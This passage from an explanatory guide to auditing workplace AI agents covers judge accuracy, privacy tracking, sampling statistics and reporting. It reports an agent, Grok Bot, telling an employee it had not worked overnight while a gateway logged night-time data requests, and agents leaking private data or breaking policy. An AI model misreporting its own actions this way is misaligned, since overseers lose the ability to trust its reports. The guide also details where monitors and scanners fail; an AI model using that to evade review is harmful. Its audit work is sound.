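The write check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy. A conversation counted as one of the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the check is designed to detect. The 53 wrong decisions are a better test, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

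In the main experiment, the software shortened the judge's transcripts by keeping only the first 600 characters of each tool result and removing the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Im tested whether these cuts explained the judge's leniency by giving it the 120 labelled conversations in full. Its agreement with the human labels barely changed, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The table shows the results with full transcripts.

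The judge could also see every tool call, including the cancellation. But additional context is useful only if the reviewer can apply it. GPT-4.1 mini did no better when it had the policy too. The stronger model did use the policy, but then marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures.

Some conversations also had a safeguard that read a short digest before letting the agent change anything. The digest contained up to 20 recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. In one of two cases that Im traced, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result, so the safeguard couldn't confirm it and rejected a valid request. In the other, the customer had proved their identity in a message that the digest left out. These cases show how missing context can produce a wrong verdict, but we don't know how often it did because Im didn't repeat the experiment with a complete digest.

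A reviewer also can't clear an agent just because the final state is correct. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was right. For example, an agent could skip an identity check but happen to be dealing with the right customer. To catch this, the reviewer has to check the transcript against the policy. Even then, reviewers may disagree. In 65% of conversations, the two annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy. This rose to 74% after they decided to judge only the outcome.

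A team can list which kinds of request to a shared agent should lead to a change in another system, even though nobody has prepared a correct final state to compare the result with. If a question about the furniture budget ends with a new order in the purchasing system, a reviewer can find the mismatch without reading the conversation.

### Listing what the agent has read

A message that contains a private fact rarely shows where the agent found the fact or on what terms someone had shared it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, built AgentPrivAudit, a system that keeps a running list of what an agent has read and consults that list before the agent sends anything. The system intervenes while the agent runs, so it is a form of monitoring, but an auditor could make the same list later from a transcript.

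After each batch of reading, a language model adds the new facts to the list, along with the five details that contextual integrity uses to describe a flow of information. When the agent tries to send a message, the model checks the relevant facts against the recipient and the purpose of the task. It can let a fact through, make it more general, or block it. For the update of 3 March, the list would ideally include "operation, about Hugo, told to Greta so that she could arrange cover", and the message would contain only the fact that Hugo was unavailable.

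The researchers tested five agents on 389 tasks with invented data in real email, chat and calendar software. Without protection, the agents leaked private information in 46.8% of tasks. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced this to 43.0%, and AgentPrivAudit reduced it to 17.8%. On average, the agents' messages were almost as helpful as before, though in one task AgentPrivAudit made a message so vague that it answered nothing.

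Wang and Zhang suspect that most of the improvement comes from writing the facts down in this form, but they can't confirm it because AgentPrivAudit also added a second model and the ability to block messages, and they didn't test these separately.

The list missed 29.5% of the private facts that the agents had read, so a reviewer could use a list like this to show that a message disclosed something improper, but not to show that it didn't. Three language models labeled the leaks, and no human had checked their labels. The tests also left out group conversations, where the audience is hardest to track, because the chat software couldn't be set up with them.

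Even so, the list shows that, without protection, 79.2% of the private facts in the tasks reached the agents at some point. A reviewer of sent messages would miss this, because an agent can read far more than its task requires and still send an acceptable message.

### The bank report in a company Slack channel

In October 2026, the press reported a disclosure simple enough to examine at each level of context. Shane Mac, the chief executive of XMTP Labs, was using Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that he had an agent called Personal CFO, which could read his bank accounts, and another called Chief of Staff, which was connected to his work Slack. His balances, the costs of a house project and payments for Netflix and car insurance then appeared in a company channel.

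*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an agent's instructions. Mac wanted a monthly report sent only to him, in his agents' group chat, "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted the report in a Slack channel called "Exec-team".

In the table, "known" means the press reported it, usually from Mac's own account. "Supposed" means a record probably exists or could have existed, but nobody has published it.

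| Rung | Record | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Known: a financial report in the executives' channel | An ordinary post, or the wrong report in the right place |
| Request | Known in substance: report only to Mac. Supposed: the exact wording | The agent sent it to the wrong recipients |
| Thread | Supposed: messages between the two agents | Which agent chose the channel |
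| Agent's inputs | Known: the two similar names. Supposed: its memory and the list of destinations it saw | Whether it judged poorly or had too little to tell the names apart |
| Permissions and audience | Known: one agent had access to Slack. Supposed: the member list and access settings on that day | Who could read the report, and whether the finance agent could post without help |
| Outside systems | Known: the post appeared. Supposed: Slack's record of its removal and of any copies | How long the exposure lasted and whether it ended |
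| Customs | Supposed: what executives normally posted there | Why a colleague might take it for a company report |

One of Mac's colleagues made roughly the mistake predicted in the first row. According to Heaton, the head of product saw the report and thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance. That was a sensible guess from the post alone. A reviewer who also sees Mac's request would judge the post differently, and nothing higher on the ladder is likely to reverse that judgment. If Mac told the agent to report only to him, the executives' channel was the wrong place, even if the software allowed the post and every member was discreet.

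The cause is less clear because accounts differ. Heaton writes that all of Mac's agents shared connections, so the finance agent could use the Slack access Mac had given another agent. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, citing the German technology magazine t3n, reports that the finance agent had no Slack access but could communicate with the agent that did. In that account, the second agent treated a report from a "CFO" as belonging in the executives' channel.

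The remedy depends on which account is right. If the agents shared a connection, Mac needed separate connections for home and work. If one agent passed the report to the other, it should have included the words "only to me". The messages between the agents could show which happened. Slack's log might not, because Heute reports that the post appeared under Mac's name.

The agent's explanation can't settle it either. It told Mac that it had chosen the "wrong audience for personal cash", which describes the error without explaining it. Grok Bot's reports about itself may also be unreliable. UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands* describes an employee who asked whether the bot had used connected accounts. The bot answered that it hadn't worked overnight, but a gateway between it and those accounts had recorded requests at night that didn't appear in the bot's own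 logs. NewCore, the company that made this finding, sells such gateways and so has an interest in the result, but Grok Bot's support team confirmed that the background checks were part of the product.

Accounts also differ on who could see the report. Heute writes that other executives could see it for about two hours, while t3n's *Kontostand und Ausgaben gepostet* (2026) calls the channel public. Slack's member list for that day would show which account is right. It's unclear whether Grok Bot's own records would help with any of this. In August, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* noted that SpaceXAI had published no documentation on the bot's action logs or how it stored long-term memory.

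### When to stop

A reviewer can stop widening the context when a further rung no longer changes the verdict. Applied too early, though, this rule would have cleared the update about Hugo. It looked acceptable as a message, and it still looked acceptable after the reviewer had read Carla's request, so the reviewer would have stopped three rungs below the list of who was allowed to know. The reviewer therefore has to reach the lowest rung that can support the finding before the rule applies. Let $m$ be that rung and $V_k$ the verdict after rung $k$. The reviewer stops at the first $k$ for which

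$$k \ge m \quad \text{and} \quad V_{k+1} = V_k$$

In Mac's case, the question of whether the recipient was wrong has $m = 2$, because the request named the recipient. The thread would change the verdict only if it showed that Mac had later asked for the report in Slack, so a reviewer would check only for that. The question of whether the agent showed poor judgement has $m = 4$, which is more context than the public record provides.

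Before reading the next level of context, it helps to write down the current verdict and the fact that would change it. This makes it harder to keep reading until something supports a suspicion, and it narrows the search. For example, to check whether Greta had approved a purchase, the reviewer needs her approval record, not everything she wrote that day.

If a reviewer can't open a record, they can't assume it would have left the verdict unchanged. The report should name the missing record, explain why it was unavailable, and state what it could have changed. For Mac's agents, a fair report would conclude from the instruction, as Mac described it, that the bank data went to the wrong recipients. It would leave open which agent chose the channel, because the messages between the agents aren't public.

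Language models often answer such a question even when the evidence can't settle it. Zhu and Pu gave five models pairs of runs that looked identical but had different causes, so the only justified answer was that the evidence didn't establish the cause. Instructions to check the evidence before naming a cause reduced unjustified answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of the models, but the other two named a cause every time. A reviewer who uses a model for this work should include a few cases that can't be settled and check whether the model's answers say so.

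### The cost to privacy and attention

Giving a reviewer more context can expose more people's private information. To judge one message, a reviewer might end up reading Hugo's note to Greta, Femi's remarks about a court hearing and a customer's medical complaint. A list like AgentPrivAudit's adds to the problem because it gathers the most sensitive facts in one place.

The higher rungs aren't always the most intrusive. The member list for 10 March and the status of an order reveal much less than the agent's memory, so a reviewer who suspects a wrong recipient can often go straight from the request to the audience. Access tiers can enforce this by making the reviewer ask for each further kind of record. The reviewer also seldom needs to see the private fact. Anyone judging Mac's case needs to know that the report contained personal bank balances, but not how much money he had.

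Privacy should still sometimes take priority over explaining an action. If the only way to find out why the agent chose a tactless phrase is to read a month of private messages, it is better to leave the cause unknown. A reviewer investigating a payment that nobody seems to have approved has a stronger reason to read private messages.

Reviewers' attention is also limited, and reviewing 20 actions a week would take about nine hours at the 27 minutes per case that the Who&When labels took. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a practical guide by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), suggests that reading about five turns before and after an important moment can be more useful than reading whole transcripts. This advice comes from experienced practitioners, not an experiment, and it depends on knowing which moment is important. In the longer Who&When logs, the decisive error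 came at step 15 of 52 on average, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). A reviewer who read only the five turns around a failure at the end would usually miss that error.

Following links back from the bad result works better. The reviewer can use parent identifiers, order numbers or the source of a memory note to find the earlier step that led to it, then read a few turns on either side. Experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues offer some support for this. A model that could move around the record and look things up found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 28% for a model that received the whole record at once. When the model had to keep choosing which half of the record contained the error, it found the right step in only 13% of cases, probably because a wrong choice early on removed evidence it needed later.

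## Reviewing many records and reporting the result

An agent that works in dozens of channels can take thousands of actions in a month, too many for anyone to review one by one. An auditor therefore has to use software to search most of the records, read a sample by hand, and work out what the sample shows about the records nobody read.

### Seven steps from question to result

Dubois and colleagues divide this work into seven steps. Their examples come from evaluations, mainly of agents solving cybersecurity exercises, not from live teams. In an evaluation, each run has a set task and often a score. A team's records usually have no score, and they contain other people's private business, so the procedure needs some changes. Suppose Ana and Ben's company wants to audit its agent in every channel over three months.

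1. Fix the question. "Is the agent safe?" is too broad to answer from logs. "How often did the agent post something that someone in the channel had no right to see?" can be answered, and the audience test supplies the standard. The auditor also needs to know which model, instructions and tools the agent had during the period, because a change in May makes April hard to compare with June.

2. Prepare the records. The auditor puts the transcripts in one searchable database and adds the channel members and permissions for each date. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their database. An audit should keep them, because a run may have stopped when somebody noticed it going wrong. Any redaction at this stage has to leave labels, or the search won't find the disclosures.

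3. Read some records by hand. The auditor picks some at random and others for a reason, such as an error message or a task that the agent finished in suspiciously few steps. For a shared agent, it also makes sense to read threads where someone joined partway through, deleted a message or told the agent to stop. This reading suggests what to look for but doesn't measure how common it is.

4. Define the signal. Two people should be able to apply the definition to the same message and get the same answer. Here it could be "the message contains an item that at least one member of its audience isn't cleared to see". The auditor also has to decide what to count, since one message with three private facts could be one fault or three.

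5. Build a scanner, a program or language model that searches the logs for that signal. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the models often refused in other words. They then had a language model sort transcripts into four categories. For the audience test, a language model could pick out the private items, and an ordinary program could compare the audience with the permissions. The model should quote the passage it relies on, because models sometimes report content that isn't there. Splitting a long transcript into parts can improve accuracy, but it could also separate Hugo's "just between us" from the post that ignored it.

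6. Validate the scanner against human labels. The people who label the records shouldn't see the scanner's answers first, and they need to read some records that it didn't flag. Otherwise nobody will discover what it misses. In a test on 400 samples, the refusal scanner chose the right category 99% of the time. That is a good result for a fairly objective question, which the researchers labelled themselves. A scanner for tactless remarks would probably do worse. The auditor has to repeat the validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

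7. Analyse the results. Someone can check a single flag and act on it straight away. A claim about how often the agent makes a mistake needs more care, because both the sample and the scanner introduce errors.

### What an automated judge missed

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measures how many faults an automated judge found in the work of an agent that takes food and drink orders. Companies already use the agent, but the test conversations came from software that simulated customers of a Singapore coffee brand. The simulated customers wrote in English and Mandarin and sent five to nine messages each. A language model gave every conversation three scores, for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising replies. A separate pass-or-fail check, the gate, decided which conversations counted as failures. People then read the full transcripts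 and tool calls.

In the first batch, the readers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system caught two of them. With so few problems, the 95% interval for its recall (the share of real problems it catches) runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while the readers confirmed 23 defects. The numbering suggests the first batch is part of the second, so these aren't two independent tests. The "one in five" in the title is a pooled estimate of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide.

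The judge had detected many of the faults. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 were about the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge had no category for either, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the gate used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A company could fix this part of the problem with little work by adding categories and sending the notes to a person.

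Other faults were harder to catch because they involved several messages. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare that message with the contents of the cart to detect the danger. The judge did better with faults contained in a single reply, such as an invented statistic. Many faults of a shared agent also depend on several events, such as when the agent repeats a price after Iris has joined the channel.

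The test conversations included unusually many difficult cases, so the judge might catch a larger share of defects in ordinary use. Only one analyst identified the 23 defects, and nobody measured how often the judge objected to good conversations. The study is therefore weak evidence that judges in general catch a fifth of faults, but much better evidence that a scanner can report no failures while serious ones occur. An auditor should check what happens to a scanner's notes before trusting a report of no failures.

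### Condensing a very long run

Some runs are too long for a person to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute that turns such a run into a timeline. The timeline shows what the agent was doing, how many tokens it used, when people intervened, and when it gave work to other agents. A reviewer can click on any label to read the passage it refers to.

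In one example, an agent wrote a machine-learning paper and generated almost 13 million tokens. It started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of those tokens, and its human operator sent 57 messages. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising", which suggests the agent spent little effort on new ideas.

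Pilditch and colleagues are cautious about that conclusion because each output could have only one main label, so the model may have labelled some hypothesising as "reflecting". There were also no human labels for comparison, so five matching labels show only that the model was consistent.

Another part of the timeline lists 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, which could help an auditor trace how a private fact moved from one conversation to another. The purpose remained unclear in 558 of these cases, and reading a file doesn't prove that the agent used what it read.

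To use Transect on a team's agent, an auditor would have to add who sent each message and how the audience changed. They would also have to convert the logs from most products, because Transect reads only two formats. Some of its default settings are unsuitable for an audit. If the user doesn't choose which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one. Its standard activity labels are based on 300-character excerpts, which could leave out the one sentence about Hugo.

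### Sampling by channel, group size and severity

A purely random sample of actions will come mostly from the busiest channels. To avoid this, the auditor can divide the actions into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Channels make sensible strata because members, permissions and habits differ from one channel to the next.

A larger channel is more likely to include someone who shouldn't see a message. If each member independently has a 2% chance of lacking clearance for a message, the chance that at least one member lacks it is about 10% in a channel of five and 64% in a channel of fifty.

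Reviewers should read a larger share of the records where an error could do more harm. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are usually few enough to check in full, and one missed error among them could be worse than a hundred clumsy summaries.

The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each stratum. Suppose the agent took 9,000 actions in small channels and 1,000 in large ones, and reviewers read 200 from each. They find 2 faults in the small channels and 20 in the large ones. Dividing 22 by 400 gives 5.5%, but this counts the large channels far too heavily. The estimate for all 10,000 actions is

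$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$$

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose reviewers read 300 independent actions and find no faults. The true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.99\%$, very close to the $3/n$ approximation. The report can therefore put the rate below about 1%, but it can't claim that the agent makes no mistakes.

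An auditor learns little about rare faults from a clean sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 trials without a fault are only about 1.3 times as likely at a fault rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. If even one wrong payment in 2,000 would be unacceptable, the auditor should check every payment against the bank's records.

The bound also covers only faults that the reviewers would recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before accepting a report that there were none. If reviewers overlook half the faults, finding none in 300 actions puts the true rate below about 2%, not 1%.

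Actions from the same thread are usually not independent. If the agent misunderstands who is in a channel, it may repeat the mistake in every reply. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if actions in a thread are no more alike than actions from different threads and 1 if they are all the same. With $m$ actions from each thread, the design effect is

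$$D = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Dividing the number of actions by $D$ gives the number of independent actions that would carry about the same information. For 400 actions in 40 threads of ten, with $\rho = 0.2$,

$$D = 1 + 0.2 \times 9 = 2.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{400}{2.8} \approx 143$$

If all 400 actions were free of faults, the bound would be about 2.1%, whereas treating them as independent would give 0.75%. Reading more actions from the same 40 threads would help only a little, because actions from 40 threads can never be worth more than $40/0.2 = 200$ independent ones. Reading two actions from each of 200 threads also takes 400 readings but is worth about 333 independent actions.

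The auditor rarely knows the correlation $\rho$. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2, but those were measured in groups of people. An agent that relies on one wrong memory note could keep repeating the same error, which would make $\rho$ much higher. Small pilot studies estimate $\rho$ poorly, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out, so it is safer to report the result for several values of $\rho$.

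Ignoring the correlation can also lead an auditor to find differences that don't exist. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 groups of ten related tasks. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis took the groups into account. An auditor who compares channels or months could make the same mistake.

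### Correcting a scanner's count

Suppose a scanner flags 3% of all actions. This isn't the fault rate, because the scanner misses some faults and flags some actions that are fine. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real faults that it flags. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of fault-free actions that it correctly leaves alone. If $f$ is the share of actions flagged, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for medical tests, estimates the true rate as

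$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.2, about what Zhang and colleagues found, and a specificity of 0.99,

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.03 + 0.99 - 1}{0.2 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.19} \approx 10.5\%$$

About 105 of 1,000 actions would be faulty. The scanner would flag 21 of them and 9 of the 895 good actions, for a total of 30 flags. The true fault rate would be more than three times the flagged rate.

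The estimate depends heavily on the specificity, however.

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 good actions | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15.0% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 12.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 10.5% |
| 98% | 20 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 30 | 0% |
| 96% | 40 | Below zero, which is impossible |

A drop from 99% to 97% changes the estimate from one fault in ten actions to none. Researchers sometimes replace a negative result with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. But in an audit, such a zero is more likely to mean that the error rates are wrong or too uncertain than that the agent made no mistakes. The formula is also useless when a scanner flags nothing, as happened with the 100 coffee conversations.

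This instability comes from the small denominator, which would be 1 for a perfect scanner but is 0.19 here. Dividing by 0.19 makes any error in the numerator about five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the denominator before trusting a corrected rate.

An auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

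$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions scanned, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of fault-free and faulty actions that people labelled. Suppose the company scans 10,000 actions and estimates the error rates from 200 fault-free actions and 50 faulty ones. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustment, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 17%. Scanning more actions would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 250 labels.

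Error rates from one set of records may not hold for another. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an analysis of three automated judges. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of web tasks but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A scanner tested on short threads could therefore perform quite differently on a channel where people talk all day.

It is usually better to have people label a random sample from the audit itself, which is what Ameur and colleagues recommend when there is money for it. In a simple version, reviewers read 50 of the 300 flagged actions and 200 of the 9,700 that the scanner didn't flag, all chosen at random. If they find 35 faults in the first group and 17 in the second, the estimated rate is

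$$0.03 \times \frac{35}{50} + 0.97 \times \frac{17}{200} \approx 10.3\%$$

The 95% interval is about 7% to 14%, much narrower than the earlier interval from the same number of labels. The auditor also doesn't need to know the scanner's sensitivity or specificity. Both intervals assume that the sampled actions are independent, so the auditor has to widen them if the sample includes several actions from the same thread.

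### When two reviewers disagree

Human labels also contain errors, so two people should both review part of the sample without seeing the scanner's answers or each other's. Zhang and colleagues did this for 80 conversations, and their figures imply the following results.

| | Second reviewer found a defect | Second reviewer found none |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found a defect | 8 | 7 |
| First reviewer found none | 1 | 64 |

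The reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. This sounds better than it is, because most conversations had no defect and two people who rarely report one will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.61$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.61 "substantial", but both reviewers found a defect in only 8 of the 16 conversations where at least one of them did. In 7 of the other 8, one reviewer had missed a real defect. For rare faults, the report should therefore include the whole table as well as the kappa.

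The two reviewers should record their agreement before they discuss the cases, because a kappa calculated after the discussion would hide how much they had disagreed. A third person can then settle the differences, and the team can clarify the definition if the same dispute keeps coming up.

Asking a language model the same question again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings of an item carried about as much information as one or two independent ratings. Using different models may not help much either. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families, but they shared so many errors that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. That study used a single dataset, so the figure may differ for team conversations.

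### Letting people answer a draft finding

Before the auditor finalizes a finding, the people it concerns should see a draft and be able to reply. This is fair, and it catches errors, because logs are incomplete. Suppose a draft finding is that Ben requested sales figures he had no right to see. Ben may answer that the finance director had given him permission by phone, or that someone else had used his laptop. The auditor should check his answer like any other evidence and record whether it changed the finding.

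Hugo should see the draft about his operation even though he did nothing wrong. He knows who he had told and what happened after his colleagues found out, and he may want the report to leave out the word "operation". The customer with the medical device should have the same chance, probably through someone they already deal with at the company.

Each person should receive only the part of the report that concerns them, without other people's private details. Replies should go to the auditor, because Ben may not want to tell his manager that the manager was the one who asked for the figures. If Ben and the auditor still disagree after about ten working days, the report can include his reply next to the finding.

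The company should act on urgent problems without waiting for replies. If the contractor can still reach the finance folder through the agent, an administrator should close that access the same day. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company may have to send this notice while the finding is still a draft.

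### What the report contains and who receives it

Another auditor with access to the same records should be able to repeat the work from the report. It needs to include:

- the question, the standard, the period, and the channels and versions of the agent that the audit covered
- the records the auditor used, those that were missing, and what the missing ones could have changed
- how many actions took place, how many the software scanned, how many people read, and how the auditor chose them
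- the scanner's model and instructions, with counts of its correct flags, false alarms and misses
- the reviewers' agreement before discussion
- the evidence for each finding, along with any reply
- each estimated rate, with its interval and the assumptions behind it
- what has to happen next, who will do it and by when.

A single accuracy figure can't replace the scanner's counts, because a scanner that never flags anything is 90% accurate if one action in ten is faulty.

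It also helps to state how many labels would have to change to overturn a result. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels would have erased the difference. A reader who knows this will be more hesitant to reorganise a team based on the result.

The company shouldn't post the full report in the channel, since that could disclose Hugo's operation again. The audience test applies to the report as much as to the agent's messages, so different people need different versions.

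| Recipient | What they need |
|---|---|
| Each person in a finding | The full finding about them, and how to challenge it |
| All members of the channel | The rates, the types of fault and the planned changes, without private details |
| Guests and later joiners | The same summary, where they can find it |
| Affected bystanders | What the agent disclosed about them, to whom, and what the company has done |
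| Administrators | The permissions and memory notes to change |
| Workers' representatives | The method, the totals and who read the logs |
| The agent's vendor | A description of the technical fault, without names |
| Whoever commissioned the audit | The findings and evidence, with names only where a decision requires them |

In a small team, even the summary may identify someone. If only one person was away in April, "health information about an absent member" is nearly as revealing as a name. The summary can instead report that the agent shared a private fact with four people who shouldn't have received it.

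### Correcting memory, permissions and harm

A fault can return if its cause stays in the agent's memory. For example, a note might read "Ben signs off the sales figures" when Ben has no such authority. Someone has to correct the note, then look for the same claim in summaries, other channels' notes and conversations that are still open. The name that Ash claimed to have removed survived in an open conversation. The administrator should then ask the agent who approves the figures, in an open session and in a new one. The auditor can keep a dated copy of the old note under restricted access, since it may be the only explanation for what the agent did in June.

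The team should narrow the agent's permissions to what the task requires. In Ana and Ben's channel, instead of the whole finance folder, the agent could read a monthly sales summary that everyone may see. The team could also require approval before the agent shares personal information. A request from a test account will show whether the new limit works. Telling the agent to "be more careful" is a weaker remedy because it still depends on the model's judgement.

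To repair the harm, the company should first tell the affected person what happened. In Hugo's case, it can remove the message, find any copies and ask the people who read it not to pass it on. Those readers will still know what it said, so the company should also ask Hugo what would help. If the agent placed a wrong order, the company should pay the cancellation fee and not charge it to the employee whose request the agent misread.

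The auditor also has to check whether the changes worked. If 10% of a certain kind of action was faulty before, 30 independent actions without a fault would be fairly good evidence of improvement, since the old rate would produce that result only about 4% of the time. The auditor should decide in advance how many actions to review, because an auditor who keeps checking and stops as soon as the results look good can easily approve a fix that did nothing. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval recalculated after each of 3,000 cases contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs.
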